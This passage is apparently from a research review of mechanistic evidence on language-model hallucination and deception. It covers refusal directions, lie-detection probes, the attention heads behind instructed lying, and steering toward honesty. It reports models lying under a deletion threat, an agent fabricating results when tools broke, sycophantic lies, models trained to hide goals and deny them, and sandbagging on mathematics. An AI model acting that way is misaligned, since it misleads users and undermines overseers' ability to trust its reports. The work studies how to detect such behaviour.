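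The best directions worked for all four kinds of name. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, one was active for LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another was active for the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine".

Next they steered the chat version of this model on 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name direction produced refusals almost every time. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly.

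The steering and removal experiments are good evidence that the unknown-name direction contributes to refusals. The steering was about twice as large as the activations, so on its own it might not reflect normal use, but the removal experiment doesn't have this problem. The evidence that misplaced familiarity produces false answers is weaker, since strengthening the known-name direction had so little effect.

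The account also explains only why a model answers instead of declining. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", the answer is false even though the known-name direction is correctly active, because Obama's name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues don't claim to explain such cases. They write that models produce "an important subset of hallucinations" when asked for information they don't have.

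Whether a model recognizes a name may affect recall as well as refusal. Certain attention heads retrieve facts about a name, and strengthening the unknown-name direction reduced their attention to the name, even when the name was a known one. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar could therefore fail to recall a fact it has stored. This would be a different route to a false answer from wrongly treating a name as familiar.

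Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, propose a different single cause. They argue that models reliably detect uncertainty, but that this signal has little influence on the output. One result from Ferrando and colleagues fits this, since a small Gemma model had some information about its likely errors but still answered. Among the questions it answered, a single direction distinguished right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance.

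Steering caused near-total refusal, which seems to conflict with the finding that uncertainty is only weakly linked to output. But the steering was far stronger than any natural signal. Both findings could be true if the unknown-name signal can stop an answer but is often too weak to do so.

### Drift towards the wrong meaning

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) proposes "a single, representation-level account" of hallucination, in which associations from training pull the model's internal state towards a familiar group of concepts that doesn't fit the prompt.

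They tested this on prompts where a small cue fixes the meaning of an ambiguous word. In one, "river" shows that "bank" means a riverbank, but the model Qwen3-0.6B answered as if it meant a financial institution. At each layer, they converted the state at the answer position into the words it most resembled. At layer 15 these were still words such as "river" and "water", but by layers 23 and 27 they were words such as "money" and "finance".

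They summarize this with a contextual alignment score:

score = alignment with words that fit the context / alignment with all the selected words.

If the alignments at some layer are 0.3 for "river", 0.2 for "water", 0.4 for "money" and 0.1 for "finance", the score is 0.5. Bhatia and colleagues treat a fall below 0.8 as the point where the wrong meaning begins to take over. Across their examples, the score at the final layer correlated with the error rate at −0.863, and they take this as support for drift as a primary cause.

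That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the same final state, using the same conversion into words. If the state resembles financial words more than river words, the model will almost certainly give a financial answer. The final-layer score is therefore almost a restatement of the error it is supposed to explain. A strong correlation at an early layer, before the answer is settled, would be more informative.

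Bhatia and colleagues replaced words in the prompt to see which concepts depended on them, but they did not change the model's internal state to see whether the answer changed. A direct test would, for example, restore the river meaning at layer 20 and check whether the model then answered correctly. Bhatia and colleagues also compared their explanations with those of ten other methods, and a language model gave theirs the highest average score for faithfulness, 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the runner-up. This suggests that their explanations better identify the relevant cue, not that drift causes most hallucinations.

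Their main test covers misread context, but a model can give a false birthday without misreading anything. They also extend the account to confusions between people, such as a model answering "Elon Musk" to a prompt that describes the entrepreneur Elon Ganor. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* similarly proposes that hallucinations arise when frequent false associations outweigh faithful ones. These accounts seem plausible for famous names and common phrases, but they explain less about false answers to questions about someone the model has hardly any associations with.

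"Drift" doesn't always refer to the same process, either. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it for changes in a model's internal state as they add context to a prompt step by step. A model could drift in that sense without drifting from layer to layer.

### Errors with and without a stored association

If false associations explain only some errors, it should be possible to separate those errors from the rest. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* by giving the same 12,293 factual prompts to two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

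For each answer, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to the later tokens and measured how much the output probabilities changed. A large change means the answer depended heavily on the name. They used the average change among correct answers as the threshold for classifying false ones. A false answer with a larger change is an *associated* hallucination, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, a city the model strongly connects with him. A false answer with a smaller change is *unassociated*, such as guessing "Portland" for the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston.

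Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA-3-8B's errors (1,406 of 8,787) and 14% of Mistral-7B's. The share depended strongly on how well known the subject was. In LLaMA-3-8B, it was about 1% for the least popular subjects and 29% for the most popular. A test set of obscure subjects could therefore make nearly all hallucinations appear to be of one kind.

Associated errors look like correct answers inside the model. Cheang and colleagues found that disrupting the representation of the name or of the final token had similar effects on both. The best probe in LLaMA-3-8B scored 0.93 at telling unassociated errors from correct answers, but only 0.69 for associated errors. The probability of the answer, a common sign of confidence, scored 0.86 for unassociated errors and 0.49 for associated ones.

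This is a problem for anyone looking for a mechanism that produces falsehoods in particular. If a model reaches "Chicago" by the same process that gives it correct answers about Obama, the mechanism behind the error is recall. The error differs from the correct answers in the content of the association and in whether it answers the question asked.

However, the division into two kinds depends on a threshold, and any continuous measure can be cut in two. Since the threshold is an average, many correct answers presumably fall below it too. The two groups could be the ends of a range, with most errors relying on the name to some intermediate degree. The differences in detection show that position on this range matters, but not that there is a gap in the middle. Researchers could test for a gap by dividing the errors into ten groups by the size of the change and checking whether detection gets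 worse gradually or suddenly.

### Two signals of error and two causes of error

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) also report two mechanisms in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, but they studied where probes get the information to predict whether an answer the model has already written is true. They trained these probes using 12 models and four collections of questions.

The researchers blocked attention from the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it didn't. They also gave the model only its own answer, without the question. The predictions in answer-anchored cases hardly changed, so the probe must have been using information in the answer itself.

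Sorting cases by whether the verdict changed guarantees some difference between the groups, but other results support the distinction. Across the unsorted cases, a measure of how much the probe relied on the question had two separate peaks. In a later test, swapping in key words from other questions changed the verdict much more often in question-anchored cases. Adjusting the model's attention according to the predicted type also improved detection, raising a score in Llama-3-8B from 0.702 to 0.791 on one set of questions.

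All these interventions changed how the probe classified an answer, not the answer itself. They are good evidence of two signals that an answer is false, but they don't show that two processes produce false answers.

One cause can produce two signals. Suppose a model has never learned where an obscure footballer was born and answers Paris. Its weak response to the name in the question and its choice of a common default city are both signs of error. Both come from the same missing fact, and supplying that fact would remove both. A signal can also have several possible causes. A low probability for the chosen word could mean that the model hasn't learned the answer, or that it has but divides the probability among several spellings.

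Luo and colleagues found that question-anchored cases tend to involve more popular subjects, as do the errors that Cheang and colleagues call associated. This similarity doesn't show that the two divisions match, because they classify different things. Luo and colleagues classify how a probe assesses both true and false answers, while Cheang and colleagues classify how much the model's output depends on the subject's name. Applying both procedures to the same answers would show how far the divisions overlap.

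### A shared tendency to answer

Someone who believes in a single mechanism can reply that a missing fact, a misleading association and a split among spellings affect only *which* false answer the model gives. On this view, the model could have declined in each case, but it answered because of a general disposition to answer. The over-compliance that Gao and colleagues propose would be such a disposition, and grading that rewards guesses could have produced it.

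The best case for a single mechanism is that the different kinds of error found in the evidence share a final common pathway, the model's disposition to answer. This can be tested, because weakening that disposition should then turn false answers of every kind into refusals.

But the disposition might also produce true answers. To test this, researchers could use only unassociated errors to find a component in one model that seems to carry the disposition. They could then weaken that component within its natural range and count how many answers of each kind become refusals. The first three rows below are invented and show what different hypotheses predict. The last row gives the refusal rates that Cheang and colleagues measured in a related experiment.

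| | Unassociated errors | Associated errors | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism specific to false answers | 80% | 75% | 10% |
| A general tendency to answer | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| Separate mechanisms | 80% | 12% | 10% |
| Measured by Cheang and colleagues | 82% | 28% | 29.5% |

In that experiment, the researchers trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 others that it had answered correctly. They then tested it on 200 new examples of each kind. The model refused prompts that led to associated errors no more often than prompts it had answered correctly, so the training did not transfer beyond a general increase in refusals. When trained on associated errors instead, the model refused only 33% of new prompts of that kind.

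The measured row looks most like what separate mechanisms would produce, but it doesn't rule out a shared disposition. The training rewarded the model for telling unassociated errors apart from true answers. Associated errors resemble true answers internally, so the model could have learned to keep giving them even if one disposition produces every answer. Weakening a component directly, without training the model to tell errors from true answers, would be a fairer test. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name direction is an obvious candidate, if researchers strengthen it only to levels that occur naturally.

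Researchers should also ask questions that don't allow a refusal, such as multiple-choice questions. If the model still makes errors, something other than its tendency to answer rather than refuse must cause them.

If the results matched the general tendency to answer, a defender of the single mechanism would be partly right. One mechanism would explain why the model answers instead of declining, but not why some answers are false and others true, because it would produce both. Developers could use it to make a model more cautious, but the model would then also withhold many true answers.

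### Which models the evidence covers

| Study | Models | False answers studied | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 18 Qwen and Llama models, 0.8B to 72B | Short factual answers | The decoding rule |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Answers about unfamiliar names | Directions inside the model |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Individual examples | Features inside the model |
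| Bhatia and colleagues | Four models, 135M to 1B | Mainly misread ambiguous words | Words in the prompt |
| Cheang and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B | Wrong completions of factual sentences | Attention, internal states and training |
| Luo and colleagues | 12 models, 1B to 70B | Answers to four sets of questions | The information available to a probe |

None of these studies examines the internals of a current frontier model. The only commercial model they cover is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Outside researchers generally can't inspect the activations of closed models, and Yeom and colleagues note that they can't check their own claim on such models without the first-token probabilities. The evidence on stronger models, such as Calderon and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, is behavioural, so it can't identify the components responsible.

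Models that write out their reasoning before answering make the claim harder still to judge. Yeom and colleagues mostly studied answers of one to three tokens, where the first token determines the answer. A reasoning model can produce one answer, discard it and produce another before its final answer, so the process that determines the answer may be spread over hundreds of tokens. Luo and colleagues included two reasoning models, but they examined signals of error rather than how the errors arose.

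The mix of errors also changes as models grow. The share of commitment failures rose from 16% in the smallest tuned Llama model to 47% in the largest. The share of errors a mechanism explains in a small model is therefore a poor guide to the share it explains in a large one, even if it works the same way in both.

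## Judging the claim that deception has a single mechanism

A claim about the mechanism of lying needs more evidence than a collection of false answers, because a model can give a false answer without having a true one to depart from, as may happen when it invents a birthday. Suppose a model selling a car is given a line about the car's accident but tells a buyer the car has never been in one. To call this a lie, researchers have to show that the model represents the accident as real, that its statement contradicts this, and that the contradiction helps the sale. If the model never took in the line about the accident, it hallucinated. If it did take in the line, but the denial served no goal or instruction, it made an ordinary mistake.

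Whether a statement is a lie depends less on whether it is false than on whether the model represents it as false and says it to mislead. A model that wrongly represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, and says "Canberra" to mislead someone, has lied even though the answer is correct.

### Showing what the model represents as true

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of the following as evidence that a model believes something:

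- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
- The model says it when it has no reason to say anything else, and contradicts it only under some pressure or incentive.
- The model went through training that it could not have done well on without absorbing it.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual if the evidence against it is in the conversation, so that anyone who reads the transcript can spot it. They call all other falsehoods introspective. They don't consider whether a falsehood serves a purpose, so their results cover more than lies.

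Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, require deception to have a purpose. They attribute strategic deception to a model only if it writes in its reasoning that it knows the truth and is choosing to depart from it, and if the falsehood serves its task. This standard is demanding, but it works only when a model writes out its reasoning candidly.

Many researchers would rather read a model's beliefs directly from its activations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested two methods for doing this on LLaMA 30B, an early open model. Azaria and Mitchell's method trains a classifier on statements labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues' method uses no labels and looks for a direction in the activations that rates a statement true whenever it rates the statement's negation false. Both methods failed to generalize in basic ways.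 For example, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier got the negations of its training statements wrong.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such methods are unlikely to succeed even if models have beliefs. Properties other than truth can fit the data. For example, the property "most people would agree with this" matches the labels on nearly all simple facts. It also tends to hold for a statement when it fails for the negation, so it could satisfy both methods. But Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models have no beliefs. In *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, a short version of the paper, they write that the arguments for that conclusion rest on a philosophical mistake.

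The problem with negation can be fixed. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) separates a direction that tracks truth in general from one whose meaning flips when a statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two. Once they were separated, the classifier correctly labelled 94% of simple statements and 95% of more complex lies. This answers the experimental objection, but the conceptual one remains because a direction that tracks what most people would agree with could also handle negation.

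Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) answer their own challenge in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* by setting out conditions for counting an internal representation as belief-like. It should be accurate, coherent (so that it doesn't endorse both a statement and its negation), uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies these conditions to probes on single attention heads and elsewhere in the model. Large models did well on accuracy, but coherence was only moderate, and uniformity depended on training the probes on varied data. Steering along the probe directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which suggests that they use these representations. This evidence is less secure than it seems, because steering can change behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally take.

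Whether a model represents truths the same way across subjects matters most for the claim that deception has a single mechanism. If a model represents truths about chemistry differently from truths about its own goals, a component that produces falsehoods by overriding the chemistry representation would have nothing to act on when the model produces falsehoods about its goals.

### The circuit for lying on instruction

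Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, made one of the most detailed attempts to find the components that produce lies. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and separated lies from hallucinations by comparing the same question with and without a reason to lie:

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth, given an instruction or incentive to lie)

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.97 when asked for Australia's capital, and 0.04 when told to lie. Its probability of hallucinating is 0.03 and its probability of lying is 0.96, so nearly all of its false answers when told to lie are due to the instruction. On a question the model can't answer, both probabilities would be high, and ordinary errors would be counted as lies. Huan and colleagues avoided this in their main ablation experiment by keeping only questions with a hallucination probability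 below 0.1 and a lying probability above 0.9.

Chat software puts a few formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply. Huan and colleagues converted each layer's activations into words, as Bhatia and colleagues did, and found candidate answers at these tokens before the reply began. In one run, "Canberra" appeared at the question mark, then "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth" at a formatting token, and finally "Melbourne", which the model gave as its answer. Candidate answers also appeared before the reply when the model told the truth.

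To find which components mattered, they silenced parts of the model at the formatting tokens. Silencing the feed-forward parts in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth despite the instruction to lie, but had little effect when it was already telling the truth. Blocking attention showed that the formatting tokens pick up the subject of the question ("Australia") at around layer 10 and the word "lie" at around layers 11 and 12. The last token before the reply then reads the result at around layer 13. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern in somewhat later layers.

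They then searched for individual attention heads, picking first the head whose silencing reduced lying most, then the head that reduced it most when silenced along with the first, and so on. Silencing 12 of the 1,024 heads reduced the rate of lying to the hallucination rate.

This is good evidence that these heads contribute to lying on instruction. But Huan and colleagues zeroed the heads' outputs, which can disturb a model in unnatural ways, instead of patching activations from truthful runs into lying ones. They also chose the heads by searching for the same effect they report, so the figure needs checking on questions not used in the search.

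A more basic worry is that the heads may only carry the instruction to lie. If they pass the word "lie" to the position where the model produces its answer, silencing them has much the same effect as deleting the word from the prompt. The comparison with truthful answers can't rule this out, because an ordinary question contains no unusual instruction. A better control would tell the model to name the country's largest city instead of its capital. If silencing the same 12 heads made it answer "Canberra" again, they would be part of a mechanism for following instructions, including instructions to lie.

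Huan and colleagues got finer control by steering the model. They computed a direction from 200 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair asked for a lie and the other for the truth, and added it to the model's activations in layers 10 to 15. When the model was told to lie, steering toward honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 0.613 to 0.597.

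They also steered a sales agent through three rounds of dialogue with a buyer. Steering towards honesty gave better combinations of honesty and sales than changing the agent's personality in the prompt. This is their best evidence that the finding extends beyond lies on command, since the agent's task was to sell, not to lie. But it concerns only the steering direction, so the 12 heads could still be specific to the instruction to lie.

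### Lies that nobody asked for

Most experiments use instructed lies because they are easy to produce and label. Researchers don't yet know whether these are representative of other lies, and the evidence so far mostly suggests they are not. For instance, most of Cooney's detectors did much worse on models trained to lie.

Wang and colleagues told a model that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth, rather than directly instructing it to lie. A direction computed from its activations detected the resulting lies with 89% accuracy. Steering along such a direction produced deception in 40% of cases without a prompt that called for it. But the researchers still wrote a reason to lie into the prompt, so the direction may partly represent the threat.

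Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, studied deception without an instruction or incentive to deceive. They gave an agent built on Qwen3-14B tasks that it couldn't complete properly, for example because a tool was broken or a file didn't exist. The agent sometimes reported the problem and sometimes made up a result. They trained a detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, using only activations from before the step that revealed whether the run would be honest or deceptive. The detector scored 0.894, and did about as well when they also left out the seven steps before that one. When they steered runs that the detector had flagged, 56% of the selected deceptive runs became honest.

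Some of these runs may not contain lies in the strict sense. An agent that guesses the contents of a missing file gives a misleading report, but it may not internally represent the guess as false. Li and colleagues did not test whether their direction detects instructed lies, or whether a direction from instructed lies works on their agent. A more direct test would be to silence heads like the ones Huan and colleagues studied in such an agent. If the agent still invented results, instructed and spontaneous deception would need separate explanations.

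### What 2,000 probes measured

The best-known evidence against a universal detector comes from Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether the system prompt, the instructions that set up a conversation, told the model to be honest or deceptive. The prompts came in pairs, and the model received the same factual sentence as its own reply under both. They left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probes couldn't rely on whether the sentence was true.

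Differences in the prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance. The facts, the layer and the choice of tokens were also varied, and none of them explained more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%.

The 70.6% figure describes how the choice of training prompts affects a detector, not how much of the difference between lies comes from prompts. It suggests that the probes learn an intention to deceive, as Natarajan and colleagues conclude, but are also sensitive to how someone describes that intention.

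Their comparison of probes bears more directly on the number of mechanisms. The standard probe had an average score of 0.689 across ten collections of deceptive and honest replies. The best single probe averaged 0.032 higher. Choosing the best probe for each collection, from probes aimed at types of deception such as bluffing or concealment, raised the average by 0.108 over the standard probe.

The larger gain is a best case because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winning probe by its score on the same collection. When they picked the winner using half of the data, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated test data for 16 types of deception. For eight of these types, the matching probe ranked among the top three, whereas three types would be expected by chance. Matching a probe to the type of lie therefore helps, but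 less reliably than the larger gain suggests.

In the same study, probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores across the test data, with an average correlation of 0.85. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that their 16 types of deception draw on a smaller number of directions for deceptive intent.

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and tested them on four other kinds of deception at two depths of the model. No single type of lie was the best training data in every case. At the shallower depth, training on exaggerations worked best for detecting a model that falsely described itself, and training on omissions worked best for detecting one that denied having hazardous knowledge. The mixture was never the best choice. The paper reports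 no significance tests for these differences, so the exact order may not be reliable.

In Moustafa and colleagues' most striking result, five kinds of probe scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on the denials of hazardous knowledge. Scores this far below 0.5 mean the probes consistently rated lies as more honest than truths. The researchers infer that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications.

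A simpler possibility is that the probe associates "I don't know" with honesty. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, examined the same test for Llama and found that 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave a score of 0.916. A probe that associates such denials with honesty would therefore score about 0.08, even if the model did not represent lies in two opposite ways. Moustafa and colleagues used a Mistral model, for which the proportions may differ, so this may explain only part of their result.

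### Probes that detect a kind of lie they never saw

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to build a general detector with far more data. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them containing a falsehood, and trained several kinds of probe almost entirely on contextual falsehoods. They then tested the probes on introspective ones:

- **Following an answer key.** The model answered a multiple-choice question the same way ten times out of ten, then changed its answer when the prompt contained a hint.
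- **Political censorship.** Models developed in China gave false answers to politically sensitive questions. All the probes scored at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.
- **Hidden goals.** Researchers had trained eight models to pursue a goal and deny it. A probe had to distinguish false denials of the model's own goal from true denials of goals it didn't have.

The probe scored between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models with hidden goals, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Seven of the eight came from Cooney's study, in which probes had done poorly, so better training data and more flexible probes can overcome at least part of that failure. The result is impressive because the same words can be a lie from one model and the truth from another, so no one could identify the lies from the text alone.

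The result is more limited as evidence about mechanisms. In the hidden-goal test, Hollinsworth and colleagues appended the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and read the activations at that point. The probe therefore detected the model's reaction to a question about an answer it had already given. Many different processes could produce lies that a model recognizes afterwards. Simply comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie worked about as well, with a median score of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

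They also kept only lies that a monitor could recognize from the model's written reasoning, even though the probes did not see that reasoning. Lies that a model never acknowledges in its reasoning might be harder to detect.

### A shared signal without a shared cause

Natarajan and colleagues found that no single probe did well everywhere, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found a general detector that did well on most tests. These findings can both be right. Suppose two numbers describe a model's activations. Instructed lies raise the first to 3, lies told to please the user raise the second to 3, and honest answers leave both at 0. A probe trained only on instructed lies uses just the first number, so it misses lies told to please the user. If a probe is trained on both kinds and adds the two numbers, it can detect both.

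| Answer | Activations | Score after training on instructed lies | Score after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Instructed lie | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Lie to please | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |

The first probe misses every lie told to please. The second catches every lie by combining two signals, one for each kind of lie, that are unrelated inside this model. Researchers who saw only the last column might wrongly conclude that they had found a single deception signal.

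In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on one type of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, such as facts about the world or facts within fiction, worked well on other types. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model replaced its own answer to a science question with the user's. They did no better when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what was expected. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them.

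Ying and colleagues propose that a model contains truth directions that vary in generality. They trained a probe on all types of truth at once, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this several times. They then trained a separate probe for each type on what remained. These probes still worked on their own type but were close to chance on the others, so the model does contain signals specific to one type of truth.

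Next they tested whether the directions affect answers. They steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong answer's. On average, the specific directions raised this ratio by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be only a combination of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones. This would match the invented example. But the effects are small and the model wasn't lying in this test, so the result doesn't establish what the general direction does when a model lies.

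Different kinds of lie can also share a signal that arises only after the lie. Suppose a model compares each finished statement with the information it has stored and registers any conflict. A probe on that comparison would detect instructed lies, lies to please and denials of hidden goals, but silencing the comparison would prevent none of them because it happens too late. To show a shared cause, researchers would need to silence a component before the model commits to its answer and find that the model then tells the truth in place of several kinds of lie.

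Post-training may also make different kinds of lies less alike. Probes trained on types of factual truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70B Llama model, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. If post-training does have this effect, the number of mechanisms could differ between two versions of the same model.

### Separate directions for knowledge and role

Al Zami and colleagues propose a middle position. A model that falsely denies having some information must both have that information and act in a way that hides it, so they looked for a direction for each.

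To find the direction for the role, the researchers had models play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and subtracted the average activations of the honest characters from those of the deceptive ones. To find the direction for knowledge, they used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial into the model's reply after every question, so the direction couldn't depend on the wording of the reply.

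The hardest test was to tell lies from honest denials that used the same words. Al Zami and colleagues compared each direction with 1,000 random ones. The last column of the table shows the score a direction must exceed to do better than almost all of the random ones.

| Model | Best role direction | Knowledge direction | Upper limit for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
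| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction passed clearly on Llama and Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but failed on Gemma, where the test included only 34 lies. The role directions passed clearly only on Mistral. On the other models, they mostly responded to wording. The direction built from roles that deny knowledge flagged 88% of the lies in Llama's full set, but also 95% of the honest denials.

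Role directions were still useful for other lies. On Llama, the best of them transferred between kinds of lie with an average score of 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single kind. Adding it to the model's activations cut the rate at which the model revealed an unfavourable fact from 0.48 to 0.20. Al Zami and colleagues warn that the direction may have worked by changing how the model speaks, and they say their findings don't show how a model produces a lie.

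The proposal is attractive because it matches the conditions for attributing a lie. Different lies could share the part that represents the truth and differ in the part that leads the model to hide it, which would explain why detectors partly transfer between them. But in the identical-wording test, the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the knowledge direction may reflect differences in topic.

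A model's knowledge and its role may not be separable, either. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional company to enterprise customers and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. Their probe detected the denials to enterprise customers with a score of 0.997. When a free user asked about the same goal, the score fell to 0.75, and at a strict threshold the probe flagged 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. If so, the role partly determines what the model represents as true, rather than only hiding it.

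### Whether hallucination and deception share a mechanism

Someone could still argue that a single mechanism produces both hallucination and deception. The over-compliance that Gao and colleagues propose is a candidate, since a model that lies on instruction and one that invents an answer both give the user what the prompt asks for. The claim leads to predictions about what researchers will find inside a model.

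| Test | Expected if one mechanism produces both | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the heads behind instructed lies | Hallucinations become rarer too | Lies fell to the hallucination rate, but hallucinations were too rare in this test to show a fall |
| Compare activations for truths, hallucinations and lies | Hallucinations resemble lies more than truths | Hallucinations were closer to truths than lies were |
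| Compare a probe for hallucination with probes for deception | They give similar scores | The hallucination probe grouped with probes for jokes and ignorance |
| Silence H-neurons while a model lies | Lies become rarer | Open |

The findings are evidence against a shared mechanism, but each is weaker than it looks. Huan and colleagues took truths and hallucinations from honest prompts but lies from prompts that asked for lies, so the truths and hallucinations may be close together only because their prompts were similar. Natarajan and colleagues trained their hallucination probe on prompts about hallucinating rather than on actual hallucinations.

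The probability of the right answer is a better comparison. On the questions that Huan and colleagues used to find the 12 heads, the right answer had a probability above 0.9 without the instruction and below 0.1 with it. Something in the model must have shifted that probability to other answers. When the model of Yeom and colleagues failed to name Saint Basil's Cathedral, the right answer still had about half the probability, although the wrong token was more likely, so that error did not require such a shift. If a model has never learned a fact, it has no right answer to suppress. A mechanism that suppresses a represented truth could therefore explain lies, but not these hallucinations.

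Lies and hallucinations may still share some components. When a model lies about Australia's capital, it replaces "Canberra" with a plausible city such as "Melbourne". When it guesses where Brenda Johnston was born without having learned the answer, it also gives a plausible city, such as "Portland". The same attention heads and feed-forward layers could produce both answers. Researchers could look for components that favour well-known cities when a model guesses a birthplace, then disable them while it lies about a capital. If the lie changed from "Melbourne" to a less famous town, the two processes would share the step that chooses a false answer. The model would still avoid "Canberra" because of the instruction to lie.
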